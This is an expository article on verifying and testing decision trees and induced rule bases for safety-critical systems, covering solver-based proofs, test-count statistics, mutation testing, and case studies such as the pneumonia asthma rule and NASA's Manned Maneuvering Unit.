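To find how far a problem extends beyond one counterexample, Sato and colleagues grow a box around it, extending each side in turn and using the solver to check whether the added strip contains another violation. When the box stops growing, the program searches for violations elsewhere and repeats the process. The finished boxes contain every faulty input, along with some harmless ones. An input filter can then send anything inside them to separate software. Finding the boxes for the living-room requirement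 took 822 calls to the solver and about 18 minutes.

A filter of this kind suits induced rules well because it leaves them unchanged, whereas retraining the model to remove one fault may introduce another. The separate software could simply shut the boiler down.

Sato and colleagues considered the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees of depth less than five. Each extra level of tree depth multiplied the time for the two broken requirements by roughly ten to a hundred, and at depth five the living-room requirement needed about 70 hours.

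### Calculating with whole ranges

Abstract interpretation saves work by calculating with ranges instead of exact values. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces it to work by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in the 1970s and describes its use on aircraft software. The analysis covers everything the program could do and possibly some things it couldn't. If everything in this set meets the requirement, so does the program. Otherwise the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false because the violation may be something the program can't do.

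Suppose a boiler shuts down when the outputs of three trees add up to a positive number. At pressures above 90, the first tree outputs between 1 and 3. The second outputs −1 below 250 degrees and 2 otherwise. The third outputs −0.5 above 300 degrees and 1 otherwise. The three lowest values add up to −0.5, so this first attempt does not prove that the boiler shuts down. The program then splits the inputs at 250 degrees, as the second tree does. At 250 degrees or more, the lowest possible total is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. Below 250 degrees, the third tree can only output 1, so the lowest total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Both totals are positive, which proves the requirement without splitting the other two trees.

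*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version of VoTE that works this way. It marks each box as pass, fail or unsure, and splits only the unsure ones. It never holds more than one chain of splits in memory. In the longest experiment, it used 68 megabytes, while Silva, a rival tool, used 51,328.

They also tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Neural networks from earlier research served as the oracle. These networks were known to break some of the system's ten published requirements, so the researchers replaced every example that did. They then trained models of 200 trees, each ten tests deep, and all were over 95% accurate on new samples. VoTE found that four requirements were each broken by at least one model, although no training example broke them.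 Correcting the examples wasn't enough, because the trees still made forbidden decisions for inputs that fell between them. VoTE took about a second per model for most requirements and about ten minutes for the slowest.

### Larger ensembles and finer faults, 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have since improved a good deal. Varshney and colleagues handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth eight by combining an SMT solver with integer programming, which optimizes quantities that must be whole numbers. Their tool also looks for counterexamples that resemble real data. These help a developer decide what to fix first, but a safety assessor will also want the unrealistic ones, since a broken sensor can produce very strange readings.

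*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification time grows exponentially with model size, and that random forests take about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. A developer who expects to need a proof should therefore consider verification time when choosing the learner.

An earthquake model shows what a solver can find that testing misses. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked a model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways after the soil liquefies. It had 100 trees of depth five, trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The four requirements were:

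- Where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, never predict spreading.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- More than 2.5 kilometres from a free face, such as a riverbank, and with weak shaking, never predict spreading.
- The same must hold where the ground is also flat.

The model was 82.5% accurate and broke all four requirements. For the third, Kumar first tested the model on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, which took three minutes and found no violation. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid had missed it because its distances were about 17 metres apart, and the faulty inputs lay in a strip 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the free face.

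Explanation tools weren't much help. At one site, the groundwater was 5.65 metres down and the model gave a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the attributes, ranked groundwater last of the four. An engineer reading that explanation would see a steep slope and strong shaking and probably find the prediction reasonable.

Kumar then retrained the model so that it had to be monotone. The new model met the shaking requirement but still broke the other three, and accuracy fell to 69.3%. Because a sum of monotone trees is also monotone, the solver could check the shaking requirement on each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 for the whole ensemble. (A sum can also be monotone when some of its trees aren't.) A different kind of model, a sum of curves for single attributes and pairs of attributes, met three of the four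 requirements at 67.2% accuracy. None of the 33 models Kumar trained met all four requirements with more than 80% accuracy.

The conflict between accuracy and safety may be smaller than it appears from those figures. Kumar mentions capping the model's output as a possible extension. If a developer capped the monotone model's score at "no spreading" wherever one of the other three requirements applies, the model would meet all four by construction. The cap would affect only sites with deep groundwater and distant sites with weak shaking, so it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

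Researchers can now also measure how widespread a fault is. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count the regions where changing chosen attributes can alter the output by more than a set amount. Their program estimates this count within a stated error and confidence. They tested it on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The count is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it weights all regions equally, whether the boiler enters them every day or never.

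### Trees that control a machine

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. A series of decisions that each look harmless may therefore lead to an accident.

Engineers often train a neural network to control a system by trial and error in a simulator, but neural networks are hard to verify. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) describes how VIPER produces a series of trees. Each tree controls the simulated system for a while, the network labels the situations the tree reached with the right action, and the next tree learns from the enlarged dataset. VIPER then keeps the tree that performs best in fresh trials. Collecting data from the trees' own runs matters because a tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided,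 so the network's runs would never have recorded them.

Bastani and colleagues used a method called VIPER to extract, from a neural network, a decision tree that plays the video game Pong. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that Bastani's team proved properties of the tree within seconds. The proof concerns only the tree, so it doesn't require knowing the reasons for the network's actions, which remain obscure. Later methods have improved on VIPER, and *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) mentions one that does significantly better when the tree has to be small.

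To prove that a controller is safe over time, a program calculates the ranges of values, called boxes, that the system can reach after each step. For example, a controller might have to keep the level in a tank below 70. If the level is below 60, the controller pumps water in and the level rises by 8 in one step. Otherwise it lets water out and the level falls by 5. The level starts between 50 and 62, and the program splits this range at 60. Levels from 50 to just under 60 rise to between 58 and 68, and levels from 60 to 62 fall to between 55 and 57. So after one step the level is at least 55 and below 68. Repeating the calculation from that range gives the same range. The level can therefore never reach 68, however long the controller runs.

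Most systems don't settle so neatly. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studies CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Its program splits the possible states wherever the tree does, calculates where the physics takes each piece, and encloses each result in a new box. The new boxes include some states that the cart can't reach, and this excess builds up with each step. An "unsafe" verdict may therefore be a false alarm, though a "safe" verdict is still a proof.

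Earlier work on tree controllers for CartPole, including VIPER, had proved safety for 10 steps. König and colleagues proved it for an average of 63.8 steps with their initial trees. They then traced each apparent violation back to the states that led to it and trained the trees further from those states, which raised the average to at least 92.7 steps, against a target of 200. A step in the standard simulation lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the proofs cover roughly the first two seconds.

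None of the trees with almost perfect scores in ordinary trials had a proof covering all 200 steps, and one tree's proof covered only the first 27. The results were much better on a second exercise, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position.

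Proofs of this kind also depend on the equations for the physical system. If the tank's real pump sometimes raises the level by 11, the level can rise from 59.5 to 70.5 and break the requirement, even though every step of the proof was correct. Using a range for the pump's effect, such as 6 to 9, makes the proof harder but more realistic.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the requirements that were written down. A model that always predicted "no spreading" would meet all four of Kumar's requirements and be right at 58% of the Christchurch sites, but it would miss every dangerous one. Three of the requirements forbid false alarms, and the fourth concerns only the direction in which risk changes. Kumar states that the requirements are necessary but not sufficient. Before relying on a proof, a reviewer could check whether the requirements rule out a rule base that always gives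 the same decision. The requirement "Above pressure 90, always shut down" does not, because a rule base that always keeps the boiler shut down would satisfy it.

Kumar's checks cover only stated ranges for the four attributes, and two of the 7,291 recorded sites were already outside those ranges.

Even a correct requirement applies to the sensor readings, which may differ from the real conditions, so the developer has to allow for sensor error, as with the pump alarm. If the boiler's pressure sensor can read 5 bar low, the developer has to prove that the rules shut the boiler down at any reading above 85 bar.

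A missing reading may not belong to any box. Many programs store it as a special value called "not a number", and any comparison with that value is false. With the test "if pressure is below 95, run, otherwise shut down", a dead pressure sensor shuts a cold boiler down. With the test "if pressure is 95 or more, shut down, otherwise run", the same failure keeps it running. The two tests agree on every number, so a proof that covers only numbers won't show the difference.

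Rounding causes smaller differences. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits holds a threshold of 90.1 as about 90.0999985. If the verifier uses the exact value, it will classify readings between the two numbers differently from the installed software. This hardly matters physically for a single tree, but an ensemble adds up hundreds of rounded values, and a total close to zero can change sign. The order of the arithmetic can also matter. VoTE adds up a forest's outputs and then divides by the number of trees, as one widely used library does, while other libraries may divide first. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore require the verifier to use the same precision and formula as the installed software.

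The solver usually checks a translation of the model, which may contain errors. Kumar notes that XGBoost, a popular program, stores a starting score separately from its trees, and that leaving it out would shift every result. Kumar confirmed every counterexample by running it through the original model. This safeguard works only when the solver finds a violation, because otherwise there is no counterexample to run. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cover both outcomes by converting the model into the verifier's format and back, then checking that the result is identical to the original.

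The installed program must also match the one the verifier examined. Urban and Miné point out that under DO-178C, evidence about source code does not apply to the machine code unless the compiler, which translates one into the other, is certified too. They describe how aircraft developers use CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like its input. For a single tree, an easier check is to run the installed program on at least one input from inside every box, on inputs on both sides of every boundary, and with each sensor disconnected in turn.

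## Testing: how many cases and which ones

A proof can settle whether a boiler always shuts down above pressure 90, but nobody can state exactly which readings mean a bearing is about to fail, so for such decisions a developer has to run the rules on cases with known answers and count the errors.

### Counting error-free tests

Suppose a rule base is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it gets one randomly chosen case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rule base that is wrong 1% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred tests without an error. The developer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

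$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error rate of 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the developer needs 299 tests. For 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995. When *p* is small, the number of tests is close to 3/*p*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

If the rules get all 299 cases right, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This means a rule base with a higher error rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that these rules have an error rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely they were to be that accurate before the test.

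The waterworks' owner accepts one missed failure in 200, for which the formula gives 598 failing bearings. At two failures a year, collecting that many would take 299 years, so the developer needs records from many waterworks or a test rig. The limit of one false alarm a month is much easier to check, since three months without a false alarm is enough.

Rules can make an error and still pass the test. To show an error rate below 1%, the developer can allow one error in 473 tests or two in 628, provided the number of tests is fixed in advance. But if the developer corrects the rules after an error, the test count restarts at zero, because inducing the rules again may rearrange the whole tree.

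A good rule can also fail testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends limiting the risk of rejecting a good system as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. It gives the example of a system whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate. If the permitted rate is 1%, such a system has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without an error.

### Thirty transformers and 376 soybean plants

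The formula can also be solved for the error rate. If *n* tests produce no errors, the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

EARL, the transformer-fault system that Michie describes, agreed with its expert in all 30 tests, but it could still disagree in up to 9.5% of cases. The soybean rules made one error in 376 tests, so their true error rate could be as high as about 1.3%, or 1.7% if they made two errors.

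Those 376 plants had nineteen diseases, or about 20 plants per disease. Even if the rules made no errors on the 20 plants with a given disease, their error rate for that disease could still be 14%. A grower whose field has one of these diseases cares more about the error rate for that disease than about the overall 1.3%.

Some developers tested much less. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton describe a prototype that helped NASA flight controllers spot electrical faults on the Space Shuttle. Its developers wrote roughly ten special cases and considered testing finished when the system passed them all.

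| Test result | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No errors in 10 | 26% |
| No errors in 20 (an average soybean disease) | 14% |
| One error in 20 (a disease with the one error) | 22% |
| No errors in 30 (EARL) | 9.5% |
| One error in 376 (all the soybean tests) | 1.3% |

### Evidence for each rule

If an engineer derives two rules from the same understanding of a pump, a successful test of one gives some support to the other. Induced rules have much less of a shared basis. A learner may have based one rule on 200 examples and the next on three, so a successful test of the first is little evidence that the second is correct.

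Random tests rarely reach uncommon rules. If a rule applies in 1% of cases, 299 random tests will reach it about three times, and three correct answers still allow an error rate of up to 63%. Testing that rule 299 times would take about 29,900 random cases, but the developer could instead choose cases that reach it.

Making a separate claim for each rule also raises the chance that at least one inadequate rule passes by luck. Suppose each of the nineteen soybean diagnoses had a true error rate of 1% and was given its own 299 tests. Each would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 62%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer needs 592 tests per disease, or 11,248 in all.

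Few projects can afford that for every rule, so the developer should put the most effort where errors would do the most damage. Suppose an inspector uses three rules to decide whether to replace a bearing, and wrongly leaving a failing bearing in place does 100 times as much harm as replacing a good one. In 3,000 random tests, the rules make no errors:

| Rule | Share of cases | Tests | Error limit | Harm per error | Possible harm per 1,000 cases |
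|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool: leave it | 94% | 2,820 | 0.11% | 100 | 100 |
| Hot: replace it | 5% | 150 | 2.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Hot but newly greased: leave it | 1% | 30 | 9.5% | 100 | 95 |

The last column is the product of the share, the error limit and the harm. The third rule applies to only one case in a hundred, yet it could do almost as much harm as the first because it has had so few tests. Moving 300 tests from the first rule to the third would cut the total from 196 to 122. These totals are pessimistic, since all three rules are unlikely to be at their limits together, but they are good enough to decide what to test next.

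### When the calculation does not apply

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent. Three thousand readings from ten pumps are not, because a rule that misjudges one reading from a pump will probably misjudge others from the same pump. In the worst case, the rule is either right on all of a pump's readings or wrong on all of them. The developer then has only ten independent tests, and the limit is 26% instead of 0.1%.

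For object detection with laser scanners, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) counts independent units, such as whole recorded sequences, separately for each operating condition. An aviation example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also sets its limit per operation. A system that looks for a certain sign while an aircraft taxis must not miss the sign in 2 or more of every 10,000 operations. Showing this by testing alone would take 14,978 operations without a miss, however many images the camera takes during each one.

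The test cases must also come from the population the rules will be used on. A test on one make of bearing doesn't give an error rate for another, and hospitals repeat tests on patients from elsewhere for the same reason. If only the proportions of each class of situation differ, the developer can weight the results for each class by how often it occurs in use, but this doesn't work for a class with no test cases.

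The third assumption is that nobody used the test data to choose or adjust the rules. Suppose a developer induces twenty rule bases, each with a true error rate of 1%, and puts each through 299 tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A developer who reported only a rule base that passed would be claiming 95% confidence for a result that was probably due to luck.

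Even when all this holds, the limit applies only to disagreements with the oracle. If EARL's expert was wrong in 5% of cases, EARL could be wrong in as many as 14.5%. Operating records have a similar weakness, because they may show that a failure happened but not what kind it was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible reading of the records and using the lowest.

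### Failure rates too low to test

Regulators often want failure rates far below 0.1%. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

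Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a very low failure probability by running the system. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 114 years. Testing can take much less time for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system received one input a day and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time would fall to 1.32 years.

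The speed of induced rules does not solve this problem. A controller that makes ten decisions a second would need about 10¹⁵ error-free tests to support the claim for a ten-hour flight. A thousand processors, each evaluating a small tree ten million times a second, would finish in about 30 hours, but somebody would also have to supply 10¹⁵ realistic, independent cases and the correct decision for each. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap simulation had made far more testing possible and that doubts about the oracle and the test equipment had therefore become more important.

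Their 1993 paper also gives a simple rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After it has run for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore supports a claim about the next thousand hours, but hardly any claim about the next million. To claim more, an assessor must have had good reason to trust the system before the tests.

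One way to include such reasons is conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars. The assessor states a limited prior belief, and the method finds the least favourable assumptions that fit it. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the error rate is at most 0.01% and wants to show that it is below 0.1%. In the least favourable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is just over 0.1%. After 2,995 error-free tests, the assessor can be 98% sure that the rate is below 0.1%. But an assessor who was only 80% sure that the rate was at most 0.1% would still be 80% sure after the same tests, because in the least favourable case good and bad rule bases would be almost equally likely to pass.

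Opaque derivation matters here because an assessor has to justify the 80%. For a handwritten rule, the assessor can rely in part on the engineer's reasons. For an induced rule, the assessor might cite the learner's record on other projects, but that is weak support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%, even if the new project is just like the others.

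Proof can make the amount of testing manageable. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone needs three billion error-free tests to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per run. If a solver proves the program correct everywhere except in a region that accounts for one run in a million, the failure rate inside that region only has to be below 0.1%, so about 3,000 error-free tests there are enough. Someone still has to justify the figure of one in a million, which is difficult because rare conditions are hard to count. If runs enter the region ten times as often, the developer needs ten times as many tests.

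Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people have the resources to collect, so it isn't fixed at a figure such as 10⁻⁴. They also report that the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. Other kinds of analysis don't reliably make up for what testing can't show. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

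### Choosing cases that find faults

A random sample is right for estimating an error rate, but it is a slow way to find faults. To find faults, the developer should choose cases deliberately and exclude them from the error-rate estimate.

The test cases should reach every rule at least once, since an untested leaf could contain anything. They should also include values on both sides of every threshold. If an alarm sounds at 85 degrees, a tester should try 84.9 and 85 and ask the oracle about both. If the oracle gives the same decision for both, the threshold may be in the wrong place. The tester should then add dangerous conditions that the records rarely contain, such as a disconnected sensor or a hot bearing with no vibration.

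*A Framework for Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Gonzalez and Abel, 2002) describes a program that automates part of this. The program finds every input value at which a rule's decision can change, and generates tests at that value, just below it and just above it. It then combines these values across the inputs and drops combinations that test nothing new. Knauf and colleagues tried it on a rule base with 71 rules that identifies 65 kinds of bird from up to 14 inputs. Testing every combination would have taken about 35 billion cases, and the program reduced this to 317.

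Mutation testing was used to check whether 317 cases were enough. It measures how well the tests detect errors deliberately put into the rules, with the original rules as the oracle. The tests caught 26 of 36 such errors. Small adjustments to the program would have caught nine more. Catching the last one required 1,063 extra cases that should not lead to any identification, which brought the total to 1,380. Such cases are easy to forget because people usually test only whether a rule applies when it should.

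The size of the step around each threshold also matters. Knauf and colleagues suggest half the smallest distance between two critical values. If a pump alarm had thresholds at 78 and 85 degrees, the step would be 3.5 degrees, giving tests at 81.5, 85 and 88.5 around the upper threshold. If someone mistyped 85 as 84, all three tests would still give the same result. A safety test should use the smallest difference the sensor can report as its step.

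For a decision tree, the developer can alter each threshold slightly, reverse each leaf's decision and delete each condition in turn, then run the tests on every altered version. If an altered version passes every test, the developer should add a test that it fails. Sometimes this is impossible because the change doesn't affect any of the tree's decisions, as with deleting a redundant condition from the shuttle-landing tree.

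Mutation testing can't reveal that a rule base is missing an attribute or that the oracle is wrong. Someone who generates every test from the rules will tend to overlook situations the rules don't cover, so engineers who haven't read the rules should write some of the cases.

### The Manned Maneuvering Unit

A NASA study shows what testers can find with carefully chosen cases. The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the Space Shuttle. It had two independent sides, A and B, and if one failed, the astronaut could return using the other. A prototype program was meant to detect a failure and choose which side to use. It had 104 handwritten rules in the rule language CLIPS, and 73 of them did little more than list which thrusters should fire for each command.

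In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) divided the possible inputs into eleven groups. They aimed for groups in which the program would get either every case right or every case wrong, so that one case could represent the rest. They formed the groups by comparing the routes a case could take through the rules with the functions listed in the documentation. They then generated thousands of cases, testing some groups exhaustively and others with two to five cases each.

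The program misbehaved in four of the eleven groups:

- With no command from the astronaut, it went into an endless loop.
- With more than one command at a time, it reported that everything was working without testing anything.
- In two groups where the suspected side still worked in backup mode, it reported a failure too early, although it went on to choose the right side.

The second fault is the most dangerous. The designers had assumed that commands would arrive one at a time, but no rule checked this. In one of Rushby and Crow's examples, contradictory inputs arrived while side A was faulty, and the program reported that both sides were good. Tests with single commands would have missed this fault, no matter how many were run. An induced tree could have the same fault, because it would send two simultaneous commands to some leaf even if every training example had only one.

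Reading the code revealed other mistakes. Four rules tested for the wrong switch setting, two rules had the same name, and one rule recorded "thruster" where the others used "thrusters". Rushby and Crow also rewrote most of the system in about 100 lines of BASIC, compared with nearly 1,500 lines of CLIPS, and understood it better as a result.

Rushby and Crow found the most serious weakness when they tried to verify that the program carried out its steps in the right order. It did so only because their version of CLIPS happened to apply equally ranked rules in the order they appeared in the file. The CLIPS documentation warned that this order was not guaranteed, and some changes to the order made the program fail completely. Thousands of tests on the same version could not have exposed the problem. Rushby and Crow suggested adding a test mode to CLIPS that shuffles equally ranked rules. Induced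 rules need this kind of test when they overlap, which the rules in a single decision tree do not.

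## Having domain experts judge the rules

Testing compares rules with recorded decisions or outcomes, so it can't reveal a fault in those records. An expert who reads the rules sometimes can. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home instead of in hospital. Their rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

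*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A doctor who used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

### Why testing missed the asthma rule

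Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used data on 14,199 patients in 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the 30% that each model ranked most likely to survive. A rule that predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics would do well in this test, because the asthmatics in the test data had received intensive care, like those in the training data.

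Every patient in the file was in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated this assumption openly, but asthma is a counterexample. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested the assumption but would have been unethical.

Making the rules more cautious didn't solve the problem either. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) penalized the program more heavily for calling a patient "low risk" who then died. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, the rules were 89.9% accurate, but they labeled as low risk 422 of the 451 patients who died. With a penalty 30 times as heavy, accuracy fell to 44.6%, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients in the low-risk group died,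 which was the 1% death rate the doctors wanted. But the penalty applies only to deaths recorded in the data, and intensive care had prevented many of the deaths that would have counted against the asthma rule.

Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. The story comes from Caruana, who worked on the project, and colleagues, writing two decades later.

### What the rule implied for the neural network

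The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the network almost certainly had too. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women more intensively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which adds up a weight for each attribute. It had also given asthma a protective weight, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

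This choice appears to sacrifice accuracy. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied a second group of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. They predicted which patients would die, suffer a severe complication or need intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. The network ranked patients by risk with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

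But the rule learner scored 0.851 on the same patients, which was not significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half the training data, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that its way of selecting attributes may explain the later drop. On the first group of patients, according to Caruana and colleagues, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02. Using a readable model therefore probably reduced accuracy by less than the gap between the network's 0.863 and logistic regression's 0.774 suggests.

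The network's expected benefits also depended on the assumption about treatment at home. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States, though they called the analysis preliminary. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

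### What the rules had not revealed

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients. The model has a curve for each attribute, showing how it raises or lowers the risk, and a chart for some pairs of attributes, and it sums the results. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The new model reproduced the asthma pattern and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, says the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the 1990s rules didn't include them. Reading the rules had exposed one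 fault in the data but missed others, so reviewing a readable rule base can't establish that an unreadable model trained on the same data is safe.

The curves also showed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients and no rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals' database stored both normal and missing values as 0. This coding can change the meaning of a rule that any doctor would accept, such as Ambrosino and colleagues' example, "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". Taken literally, the rule would also cover every patient with normal blood pressure, because their readings are stored as 0. The program presumably handled zeros separately, but reviewers can't tell that from the rule, so they need the list of codes as well.

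Experts can recognise a bad rule without knowing what should replace it. A doctor can delete the asthma rule, but other rules may still rate the same patients as lower risk through a related attribute such as wheezing. The doctor could instead make asthma raise the predicted risk, but hospital records can't show how much risk these patients would face at home. A handwritten rule that sends every asthmatic patient to hospital avoids the need to estimate that risk.

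### Do people notice errors in a model they can read?

The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors already knew. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied how well people notice less obvious mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats, most of them with help from a pricing formula. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the price it produced, which was the same either way.

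The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. This was reasonable for ordinary flats, but the researchers invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting its output, so they had understood it, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

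In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the error. In the fourth, people who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the price more, and again seeing the formula made no difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula had given people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange flat.

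The participants were members of the public using a formula for house prices, so the results may not carry over to doctors reviewing rules. The researchers designed the three-bathroom flat by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. Being able to read the model therefore helped them find a case it would get wrong, even though it hindered the participants who were trying to use it.

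### Why a longer rule can seem more believable

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) examined whether people prefer short rules, as might be expected of reviewers. It reports 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. In about 2,000 of these, people compared two rules, usually a short one and a longer one that covered a similar number of examples. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, films, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. The researchers chose these topics because people could understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

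People showed no general preference for the shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they slightly preferred the longer ones. The mushroom data shows a possible reason. One rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, which covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, but requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The longer rule sounds more expert, although the shorter one is much easier to use.

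Experts may react the same way. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors found rules more plausible when researchers listed extra patient characteristics alongside them. Redundant conditions, which were common in the shuttle-landing tree, could make a rule more convincing without adding evidence for it, so a developer should remove them before review.

A believable rule also does not necessarily improve the decisions of people who study it. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), from Stephen Muggleton's research group, proposes measuring this effect directly by comparing people who study the machine's rules with people who see only the examples. The effect is the first group's score on the task minus the second group's. If inspectors who studied a set of pump rules judged 70% of new cases correctly, and similar inspectors who saw only the examples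 judged 76% correctly, the effect would be −6 percentage points and the rules would count as harmful. This could happen even with accurate rules, if people misunderstood or misapplied them.

### How much an expert's approval is worth

The pneumonia study supports Michie and Hayes-Michie, who wanted people to be able to read the rules in systems for critical tasks. More tests on the hospital records would not have exposed the asthma rule. A proof would have exposed it only if someone had thought to specify that asthma must never lower the predicted risk. The case for readable rules is therefore strongest where people's actions affected the recorded outcomes, as in most medical data.

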